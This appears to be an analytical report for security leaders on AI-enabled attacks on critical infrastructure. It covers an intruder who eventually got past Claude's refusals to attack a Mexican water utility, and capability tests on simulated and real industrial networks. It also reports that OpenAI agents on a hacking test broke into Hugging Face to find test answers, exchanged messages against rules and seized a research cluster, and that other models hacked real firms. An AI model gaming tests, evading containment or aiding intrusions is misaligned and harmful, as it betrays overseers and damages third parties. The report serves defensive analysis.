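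The diagnoses also differ, most clearly over the role of people. Woods wants a human in the loop for every production decision. In the Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the IT Infrastructure Sector* (2026), Kris Lovejoy, head of strategy at Kyndryl, which runs IT systems for other companies, warned that companies get a false sense of safety when they build a process around AI and then scatter human checkpoints through it. Lovejoy recommends designing the process for AI and putting people at a few chosen points, with real power to intervene. The two positions are compatible if Woods's thresholds are set carefully enough that control-room operators don't have to approve hundreds of recommendations a shift, which would make their approval a formality.

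Energy companies are also less able than banks to follow Brickey towards automated response. A bank's software can block a suspicious payment and release it an hour later. Until plants have more precise containment tools, their strongest automated response will often be to shut down, which is what they are trying to avoid.

### Shared tests, registries and evidence for boards

For much of this, Woods recommends doing the checking once and sharing the result, as in CyTRICS (Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems), a voluntary programme in which the Department of Energy tests energy equipment for weaknesses at six national laboratories. Woods proposed extending it to AI risks and creating equivalents in other sectors. GE Vernova is one of six participating organisations, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Strengthens Energy Sector Cybersecurity Through Expanded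 GE Vernova Collaboration* (2025), so the company knows how the programme works but is also recommending the growth of a programme it belongs to. The department appears receptive. Andrew McClure, who directs its cybersecurity office, put AI among the office's top three priorities and said that securing AI systems would be a big area of focus, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Cyber Chief Warns Industry*.

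Woods and the board also discussed shared registries of reliable AI agents and validated datasets, which operators could consult to avoid repeating the same verification. Lovejoy proposed that each company should have to keep an inventory of the AI systems and agents it runs in critical environments. The inventory is easier to defend than a shared registry, because a company cannot withdraw an agent's access or retire it without knowing that it exists. Kyndryl already keeps such an inventory. A shared registry of reliable agents conflicts with ISA's finding that agents change between reviews. An agent that passes in March may have new tools by June, so the registry would have to track versions and repeat the tests.

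Kyndryl partly addresses the problem of testing agents safely by running each candidate in a deliberately degraded digital twin and scoring how well it carries out its task before allowing it into production. ISA's energy paper also favours testing in digital twins, which suits plants because operators can't risk an agent misbehaving on a live turbine.

For boards, Woods wanted evidence in place of statements of intent. A board would ask management for:

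- an inventory of AI systems, each with an owner and a risk classification
- reports of validation and adversarial testing
- figures on AI use and data protection
- assessments of suppliers and the relevant contract terms
- plans for AI incidents, and results of exercises
- regular reports on risk, maturity and incidents

GE Vernova says its board's Audit Committee already assesses cybersecurity practices periodically. The list would give such a committee much more to look at, but some items are more valuable than others. Williamson warned boards not to concentrate on the controls that are easiest to document, and an inventory is far easier to produce than proof that staff can contain an intruder. Some evidence does not exist yet. Lovejoy said nobody can reliably reconstruct what information a model had, and how its owner had configured it, when it made a past decision. A board investigating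 an AI-related outage might therefore never learn why the system acted as it did.

### How far the findings can be trusted

The eight agreements came from a few participants who were not independent of one another, although Clinton presents them as the work of organisations that prepared their reviews separately. *ISA Board* lists Woods, Williamson, Brickey and Lovejoy as directors of the Internet Security Alliance (ISA), and Williamson chairs the board. They spoke at the same meeting, and ISA's papers mix their views with those of other directors. For example, the energy, defence and IT papers all include the idea of tying modernisation money to security, each time as part of the board's discussion, so the three sectors' agreement could come from one conversation.

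Of the four, only Williamson is a CISO. Woods works for one, Brickey's title is "cybersecurity evangelist", and Lovejoy used to lead Kyndryl's security practice. More importantly, the energy case came from GE Vernova, a manufacturer, and not from a utility, pipeline or water company. GE Vernova runs factories with their own OT and knows its customers' equipment, so its complaint about containment is credible, but a company that has to keep a city supplied might rank its concerns differently.

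The AI comparison seems to have understated differences. Clinton reports that all five sectors found annual assessment inadequate. Williamson and Lovejoy said so plainly. Woods asked for continuing tests and Brickey for monitoring, but ISA's papers do not record either saying that annual assessments had failed.

Editing also changed the papers. In a written submission of 7 July, Lovejoy (2026) recommended "mandatory fail-safe and human override requirements" for energy. The corresponding passage in the revised IT paper lists fail-safe controls among energy's priorities but omits the word "mandatory" and any mention of human override. It also drops the submission's call for mandatory security certification of defence systems, though the paper keeps Lovejoy's compulsory inventories. The submission is an uncertain guide to Kyndryl's position, since it describes what the company "would likely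 advocate".

ISA also stands to gain from some of the recommendations. The energy paper includes a plan to make ISA the recognised body that convenes sectors on trusted AI within three years. In November a competitor, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which has nearly 50 member companies, added chief executives from six more sectors and published its own guidance on AI threats, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*.

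### Incentives or mandates

Of the points of agreement, the preference for incentives over mandates deserves the least weight, because ISA held that view long before the study. In 2005 it chaired a working group on using market incentives "rather than regulation" to improve private companies' security, according to the Internet Security Alliance's *The ISA History of Thought Leadership, Advocacy, Programs and Success*. Two months before the July meeting, Clinton (2026) argued in *Opening Statement ISA President Larry Clinton World Economic Forum Cybersecurity Debate* that thirty years of regulation had failed.

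Some of Clinton's objections to regulation are strong. Rules enacted in 2026 might not take full effect until 2030, when the models they address will be long out of date. Overlapping rules use up staff time, a complaint that Brickey shared. Fines also can't enable a company to withstand a hostile state alone. Clinton would instead reward companies that meet a set standard, through measures such as preference in government purchasing, protection from liability, tax relief or state-backed insurance. New rules would have to pass a cost-benefit test and would expire if they failed it.

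The argument that regulation has been shown not to work is much weaker. Clinton, in *Thoughts from the World Economic Forum Reimagining Cyber Regulations*, cites a book by Hubbard, who found no study showing that traditional regulatory methods improve security. The absence of such studies does not show that regulation fails, and evidence is at least as lacking for incentives, since Clinton told the Geneva debate that "we have never tried a concerted market incentive program". Rising numbers of attacks do not show that regulation fails either, because nobody knows how many would have succeeded without the rules. The Internet Security Alliance's *ISA National Defense Cyber Threat Report* cites health care, which has been under US security rules since 1996 and is still among the least secure sectors, but hospitals might be even less secure without those rules.

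The best argument for mandates starts from ISA's own premise. If much of the benefit of one company's security goes to others, some companies will spend too little. Those least interested in security are also the least likely to apply for a voluntary reward, and attackers can target them. Compulsion does seem to make companies act, judging by the motives that Bridewell's respondents gave. The US energy sector could provide better evidence, because the North American bulk power system has long operated under mandatory security standards, NERC CIP, which ISA's energy paper does not mention.

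Incentives and mandates are closer in practice than the debate suggests. Williamson wants to tie eligibility for defence contracts to a security certificate for AI systems, which amounts to a mandate for companies that depend on those contracts. The board doubted whether the existing certificate for defence contractors had improved security, so the proposal includes measuring results from the start. Incentives need inspectors as much as rules do, and Clinton concedes that nearly every proposed incentive depends on independent assessment and that there are not enough competent assessors. He also wants the standard of "reasonable security" to come from a handbook that ISA publishes with the National Association of Corporate Directors, which would make ISA a judge of who qualifies.

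Another weakness of incentives is that legislators have to fund many of them. Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, said on 2 December that the country was seeing the results of deferred investment in security, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. Politicians like to spend on things their constituents can see, Bergin said, and a secure network is invisible. Unlike a mandate, tax credits and grants for utilities would need votes from those politicians, though the utilities' customers would probably pay for a mandate in their bills.

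## Tests of AI models on industrial targets and the intrusion at a Mexican water utility

The worst scenario that Woods put to the ISA board, malware spreading by itself through substations, was only a forecast. By December 2026 there was evidence on parts of it, from laboratory tests and from one real intrusion that came to the edge of a water utility's industrial systems. To weigh this evidence, it helps to separate three tasks that face anyone who wants to attack a physical process:

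- Planning means working out which equipment matters and what to do to it.
- Reaching means getting from the internet or an office network to a machine that can send commands to that equipment.
- Controlling means making pumps, breakers or turbines behave harmfully for long enough to matter, while operators and safety systems push back.

Being good at one of these tasks does not make someone good at the others. A person who has studied a pumping station's manuals may never get past its firewall, and a person logged in to its controller may not know which setting would burst a pipe.

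### The Monterrey intrusion

The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility is unusually well documented because others were able to read the intruder's conversations with the AI. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found them while testing new ways of spotting attacks online, according to Claims Journal (2026). The conversations came from a campaign against Mexican public bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations as victims besides the utility. Nobody has identified the intruder.

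Of the organisations on Gambit's list, the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied that it had suffered one, and the utility did not immediately comment. Gambit credits the models with the vast majority of the technical work, but says the intruder hacked into several organisations manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Gambit asked Dragos to study the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos reviewed more than 350 of the intruder's files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. Claude planned the work and wrote and corrected the tools, while the GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. According to Dragos, such tools normally take days or weeks to write, and Claude wrote them in hours.

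In January the intruder, already inside the office network, asked Claude to survey it. Within hours Claude had identified a server that passed data between the plant and the office and let staff monitor and manage industrial equipment. The intruder had not asked for industrial targets and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Without Claude, a thief looking for personal records might well have passed over the server. Dragos points out that far more people attack office networks than industrial ones, and that AI could now direct the larger group towards plants.

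Dragos says that the AI supplied the intruder's knowledge of OT and that current models bring no new OT-specific capability. Both can be true if the knowledge was new only to the intruder. Any control engineer would have recognised the server, and Claude looked up the details in the supplier's documentation. An operator who had already protected such a server against a knowledgeable intruder therefore has little new to fear from this case, but operators can no longer rely on such a server going unnoticed.

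### What stopped the intruder

The intruder did not get past the server's login page because Claude's automated attempts to guess the password failed. Dragos found no further sign that the intruder had entered the OT environment.

The defence was weak, because a single password protected a page that anyone on the office network could reach. If the utility had kept a factory-set password, the same attempts might have succeeded. The intruder would then have had access to a platform for monitoring and control, but might not have known how to use it to harm a water network.

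The AI companies' safeguards did not stop the intruder in time. Claude at first warned that the requests looked malicious, and it kept refusing some of them during the campaign, but the intruder eventually got around the refusals. An Anthropic representative told reporters that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Gambit recovered the files in late February, so the bans probably came after the failed attempt at the utility. Anthropic also feeds examples of misuse back into Claude, and the representative said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, contains probes that can disrupt misuse.

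OpenAI also banned the intruder's accounts and said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. Yet Dragos found that the intruder used GPT models on the stolen data throughout the campaign. Both statements could be true if the models refused requests that looked like hacking and accepted ones that looked like office work. Either way, a CISO cannot treat a developer's refusals as one of the plant's own defences.

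Dragos concludes that defences aimed only at keeping intruders out will become less effective, and that operators also need to detect and respond to activity inside their industrial networks. Dragos sells software for that purpose, and in Monterrey a preventive measure, a password, stopped the intruder. Its advice still makes sense there, because the intruder had already compromised the utility's office network and only the password protected the industrial one. A burst of failed logins is also among the easiest things for a monitoring system to detect.

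### Plans drawn up from supplied information

The Monterrey intrusion is one example of a model choosing a target in a real network. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested attack planning on a much larger scale and published the results in October 2026. It ran ten models through 16,980 tests on planning attacks against industrial systems such as water treatment and electricity distribution, according to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

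More than four-fifths of these tests (13,884) required a single decision, 2,520 required a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs. Three of the ten models, all commercial, produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, and the "90%" in the headline refers only to them. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

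Frenos gave the models information about the systems and had them work in simulated environments, so the models did not have to discover what a plant contained or get into it, which is where the Monterrey intruder failed. Frenos acknowledged that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker would not have. The significance of the 90% figure depends on whether Frenos counted such plans as workable. Frenos said that its study did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

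Outsiders cannot easily check the results because Frenos did not name the models. Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but it makes the conventional recommendations to separate networks better, restrict remote access and watch for suspicious activity.

The gap in scores between commercial and open-weight models matters because nobody can ban a user who has downloaded a model. Anthropic and OpenAI could ban the Monterrey intruder only because their models run on computers they control. The open models probably scored lower because they were less skilled or refused more often. Yeni Safak links the gap to differences in safeguards, but weaker safeguards would make a model more willing to help, so they cannot explain low scores.

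If the difference is one of skill, it may not last. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones and expects them to match the hacking ability of today's strongest models during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body whose tests Haigh relies on, measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps by closed ones.

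### Getting through a simulated network

AISI's own tests mostly measure whether models can reach their targets. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs models to attack them. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on this network and another called "Cooling Tower", describes the latter as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newest and hardest network, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, is unrelated to the energy sector.

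| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
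| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview, which some electric utilities also use for defence, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT part of the network, so the result does not show what it could do in the industrial part.

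A month later, a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three attempts out of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that large gains do not always require a new model release. If a CISO rates the danger by model name, that rating could therefore become outdated without any announcement.

Both networks were easy targets in several ways. AISI gave the models access at the start and told them to attack, nobody defended the networks, defensive tools were missing, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The Cooling Tower result extends this to a simulated industrial target and is the closest these AISI tests come to the attack plant operators fear. But three successes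 in ten attempts on an unmonitored network are far from showing that a model could successfully attack a staffed control room.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend. The estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

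Zero Energy addressed some of the objections to the earlier tests. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, gave it stronger protections and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to take over its target, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

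The test still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team watched or responded, the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI says that a real attacker would first have to gain access to the network, deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, and evade the defenders or act faster than they do. It expects such models, together with agentic attack frameworks (software that lets a model carry out many steps of an intrusion with little human direction), to help attackers automate their work.

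Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Haigh wrote in a post covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

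Zero Energy tests the office side of an energy company. An intruder who took over the office network would still have to cross into the industrial one, as the Monterrey intruder tried and failed to do. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take offline any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. A power company can aim for that on its office network, but controllers that must wait for a maintenance window cannot be patched within hours, so their safety depends even more on the barrier between the two networks.

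### From moving a machine to controlling a process

Booz Allen, a US consultancy, ran a test on real equipment that went further towards control. Its laboratory in Virginia has a mock manufacturing plant with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones of a working factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that frontier models met all eight attack goals. In the last test they found the robotic arm, took it over and moved it. The models knew the boundaries of the network but had no engineering documents or guidance on OT, so this is also better evidence about planning than the Frenos study.

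In one run, a model breached the outer defences and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. With so little warning, staff would probably have to shut the site down if they lacked the precise containment tools that Woods asked for.

Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment blocked a remote motor start. The models often found another route. Most of what they did relied on factory-set passwords and the devices' normal functions. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists and days of effort. A plant that changes its passwords would be a harder target than Booz Allen's, and a password also withstood the attack in Monterrey.

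The models paused for a person's approval before anything physical happened because the laboratory's safety rules required it, so the pause shows little about whether they could have continued alone. Booz Allen's commercial interest is a more important caveat, though it is no reason to doubt that the arm moved. The company sells Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, and a test in which attackers are too fast for human defenders helps to sell it.

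A robotic arm, however, is easier to misuse than a gas compressor or a water network, because it goes where its controller sends it. A compressor has relief valves, alarms, often a safety instrumented system, and operators who can see that something is wrong, all of which an intruder has to defeat or mislead. Booz Allen's models made some progress on this. One took over a control-room display and identified that it could send commands to controllers while showing operators false readings. Another identified a protective relay, which cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, as critical to safety and found a possible way to take control of it. That is planning, and it would take a further test to show that a model could damage equipment with the safety systems in place.

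Real attackers are working on the same problem with less protected targets. Their AI-written scripts can both read from and write to Siemens controllers exposed to the internet, according to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The targeted models include safety controllers. Attackers can reach exposed controllers easily because they don't have to cross an office network first. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, and warn that some owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because a contractor set up the remote access.

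Attackers have already caused physical harm without any known help from AI. Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. In France, hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires. Nobody has publicly attributed the American or British incidents to AI.

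The fact that an attack has not been attributed to AI is only weak evidence that AI played no part. A victim sees logins, scripts and changed settings, and usually cannot tell whether a person or a model was behind them. Dragos found that the Monterrey tools relied on well-known techniques, and investigators learned how much Claude had done only because they could read the intruder's files. Without those files, the intrusion might have looked like an ordinary break-in to an office network, followed by some failed logins on one server.

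## The AI agents that broke out of company tests in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. They had been taking a hacking test inside OpenAI and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

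### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events during the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

OpenAI gave its full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never intended to release. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and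 by 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the agents already had the answers OpenAI's grading would accept, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

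The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs, and on 30 July it reported three more break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error involving Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's production data. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

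Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. One of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after a set-up error by the same contractor, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said this was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a sealed environment. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what else its model had done.

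OpenAI's agents therefore broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's and Meta's used access that people had left open. The difference matters for judging the models, but it matters less to the companies the agents broke into.

### Intruders without a motive

Security teams usually plan with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they are able to do. Teams often use motive to rule out attackers, as in Harrington's argument that criminals want money and states fear retaliation. Neither consideration restrains an AI agent that is trying to pass a test.

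The victims' characteristics had little to do with why they were attacked. OpenAI's agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. One of Anthropic's victims had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. Another was a security company that Claude did not know existed. Its automatic scanner ran a harmful program that Claude had put online for an imaginary target. A CISO at any of these companies could have listed every group with a reason to attack it without including the actual attacker.

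A utility is unlikely to store the answers to an AI test, but it could share a name with a fictional company in one. Some tests include industrial scenarios, such as the simulated control system that AISI used. If someone left such a test connected to the internet, an agent sent to attack an invented water company might find a real one with the same name. Nobody has reported such a case.

The gap in the threat model affects priorities more than the choice of defences. Anthropic's models mostly got in through weak passwords and similar failings. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as new in the intruder's speed and autonomy, but its remedies are familiar ones, such as isolating systems and limiting what each account can do. A well-defended gas company does not need a new kind of firewall against a stray agent,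 but it can no longer leave a system weakly protected because nobody would bother to attack it.

Chris Krebs, who led CISA during the first Trump administration, suggested that security leaders should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Shutting down an agent is harder when it belongs to someone else. Hugging Face could evict the agents from its servers, but only OpenAI could stop them running, and it did not start to do so until 19 July.

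A company can also cause such an incident itself. Security teams are starting to use AI agents to find weaknesses in their own networks, as GE Vernova has done. The security company Sophos warns that an agent permitted to attack one network may not stay inside it. The agent may go on to attack suppliers or, at a power company, move from the office network towards the plant.

### Near-misses for infrastructure

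Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argued in the trade magazine POWER that operators should treat the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as near-misses, which safety engineers investigate as seriously as actual accidents. He reasoned that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it.

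The incidents fit this slogan only partly. OpenAI's agents had regained internet access by 8 July but did not run code on Hugging Face's servers until 11 July, so their attack took days. Hugging Face also noticed within days, and by 16 July it had closed the original hole and rebuilt the affected machines. Anthropic's cases better support the slow part of the slogan, since at least two victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them in late July. Booz Allen's laboratory test, in which a model reached the control zone within minutes, is better evidence for the fast part.

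Simonovich expects suppliers to secure current versions of their products and stop supporting older ones, which would leave operators with a lot of unsupported software. Siemens Energy supplies power equipment, so its decisions will affect how much there is. Simonovich recommends steps over three periods, but each faces an obstacle in a working plant.

| Period | Steps | Obstacle in a plant |
|---|---|---|
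| Short term | Write, check and install patches faster and more often | Suppliers can speed up the writing and much of the checking, but installation still waits for a maintenance window |
| Medium term | Add compensating controls, restrict each account to the access it needs, list and monitor equipment, save copies of known-safe settings | These suit old equipment but take staff time, which small operators lack |
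| Long term | Plan and pay for security upkeep over the whole life of equipment, starting at the design stage | Most benefits come with new equipment, and operators will run much of what they have for another decade or more |

The medium-term steps therefore matter most for an operator today. They don't depend on the near-miss argument, since NIST recommended much the same before these incidents. The argument is a reason to take them sooner, but that reason is open to challenge.

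The incidents affected Hugging Face and other victims directly, but it is debatable how close they came to affecting critical infrastructure. OT-ISAC, a group through which industrial operators share warnings, rated the immediate threat to plants as low in *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Nobody had reported an agent reaching an industrial network, an engineer's workstation or a safety system, and members that used neither Hugging Face nor autonomous agents did not need to act. However, OT-ISAC rated the incident's strategic significance as moderate to high. It advised members to make sure that AI agents cannot directly reach plant networks or safety systems, and that they share no accounts with the systems that support the plant.

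OT-ISAC published this on 24 July, before Anthropic and Meta disclosed anything. In one of the cases Anthropic later disclosed, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company with an exposed application. It stopped only after concluding that the company was real. A similar search could find a water utility's controller on the public internet, and the agent might change something before working out what it had found. Simonovich's comparison is therefore fairest for the small, exposed operators that are least able to follow the advice.

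The test conditions also limit the comparison, because the developers had switched off the safeguards they put on released products. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production set-up can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. A utility that buys a commercial AI service therefore gets safeguards that were off when the agents escaped in July. But OpenAI expects other companies' models to reach comparable ability soon, including downloadable models whose safeguards users can remove.

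### Meetings with utilities and an open letter

OpenAI's talks with power companies about grid security began on 20 July, the day its investigators connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. The timing was probably a coincidence. Four days earlier, Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, told S&P Global that US officials had encouraged utility executives and AI developers to talk to each other. OpenAI also hosted CISOs from a dozen large utilities at its San Francisco headquarters in July, according to *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026).

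By September the incidents were on the agenda of OpenAI's meetings with the electricity industry. The company met utilities including Dominion Energy and Southern California Edison, and then its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to electricity executives in Colorado Springs. He described how OpenAI tries to prevent the misuse of its models against the grid, and raised the possibility of working with the utilities through Daybreak, OpenAI's subsidised security programme.

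On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that defenders had limited time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter, which appears in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, ahead of everything except critical business operations. It also asks governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to offer access to models, funding and hands-on help.

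When a system, such as one in a plant, cannot be patched without disrupting an essential service, the letter recommends that its owner apply compensating controls and verify that they work. Verification is the useful part, because an untested firewall rule may protect nothing. A CISO could also use the letter to get a board's attention, since so many technology companies signed it.

The letter is less useful as a promise. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) points out that the signatories set no deadlines and committed no specific investments, although OpenAI announced its $1 billion for Daybreak a week later. The letter is about attacks by people who use AI. It does not mention the July incidents or ask developers to contain the models they are testing, even though OpenAI had published its long account the day before of failing to do so.

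### Buying defence from the company behind an incident

OpenAI's first statement about the break-in (OpenAI, 2026) ended by encouraging defenders to apply for access to its models. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it'd be a shame if something were to happen* mocked a later offer of advice by likening it to a protection racket. The comparison is unfair in that OpenAI did not intend the attack. But a company that sells security tools gains when its customers are frightened, and the frightening evidence here came from OpenAI's own models.

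A CISO who refuses to buy from any developer with an incident would have to rule out OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The refusal might also reward the wrong company, because Anthropic found its three cases by searching its old tests, and a developer with no known incidents may not have searched. Developers would have less reason to search if disclosing incidents lost them customers.

The more serious concern is that a utility using an AI tool to find weaknesses in its network may have to trust the developer to keep the list of those weaknesses safe. OpenAI's agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, and the company missed the significance of its early warnings for weeks. No customer data leaked, but a buyer can reasonably ask which systems would hold its results and who can stop a misbehaving agent. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity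 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Hugging Face found a partial way round the problem. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. A large utility could do this, but a small one would struggle to find the staff. Hugging Face also accepted help from OpenAI, whose AI had broken in, and joined its access programme for defenders within days.

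Buyers would be better off if they did not have to rely on the developers' own accounts. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Regulators may add more information. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, including whether European organisations had been affected, and it received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

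The legal outcome is uncertain because the EU's AI Act exempts some research activities. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Published findings would be more useful to CISOs than a fine because they could show how well each supplier contains its own models. Bloomberg did not report any plan to investigate Meta, which has disclosed the least.

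## The rise in agent-driven attacks in late 2026 and the order of defences

The companies whose agents escaped in July had not meant to attack anyone, but from late August criminals and state-linked groups used similar agents to attack deliberately. They mostly used agentic attack frameworks, several of which began as tools for testing a network's defences with the owner's permission. Reports from that autumn mention ARTEX most often. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it in October because attackers were abusing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. By then other people were circulating their own versions.

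ARTEX has no built-in AI model, so users must connect one. It works with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially a cheap family from DeepSeek that showed few visible safeguards. The surge therefore owed less to the strongest frontier models than to frameworks that work with cheap ones. Developers cannot stop these attackers by restricting their best models, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

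### Reports from October and November

On 21 October, Microsoft reported that a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX since September against hundreds of organisations, some in energy. The group had broken into cloud applications belonging to ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, and used them to reach its customers. It tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems, making 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases it gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems in under three hours. Singh (2026) adds in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* that most of the attempts failed, that Microsoft did not treat a successful login as proof of stolen data, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations.

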